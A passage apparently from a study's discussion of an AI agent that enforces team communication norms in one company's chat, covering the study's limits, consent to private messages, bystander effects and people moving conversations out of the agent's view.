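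These accounts come from one company and concern one agent, and 11 of the 17 participants were software engineers. One participant guessed that their team was using the chat less, but the study didn't measure this. The agent had no power to punish anyone. An agent that could affect someone's pay or access would probably make people more guarded.

The positive reactions were mostly about practical matters, such as where to hold a discussion or whether work had drifted from the plan. Remarks about tone caused much of the trouble. A designer could therefore limit an agent to enforcing rules that the team has explicitly agreed on, and leave manners to people. Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams negotiate such boundaries themselves. Formal consent may not be enough. The company's teams could choose who received private messages, but one participant didn't remember anyone agreeing to them.

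An agent that steps in can also weaken the enforcement people already do. One participant noticed that when the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with it and stopped replying. If people treat a monitoring agent the same way, they may stop speaking up about violations it has missed. The move to private chats is the opposite of what Arkin hoped a watching robot would achieve, because it leaves the monitor with less to observe.
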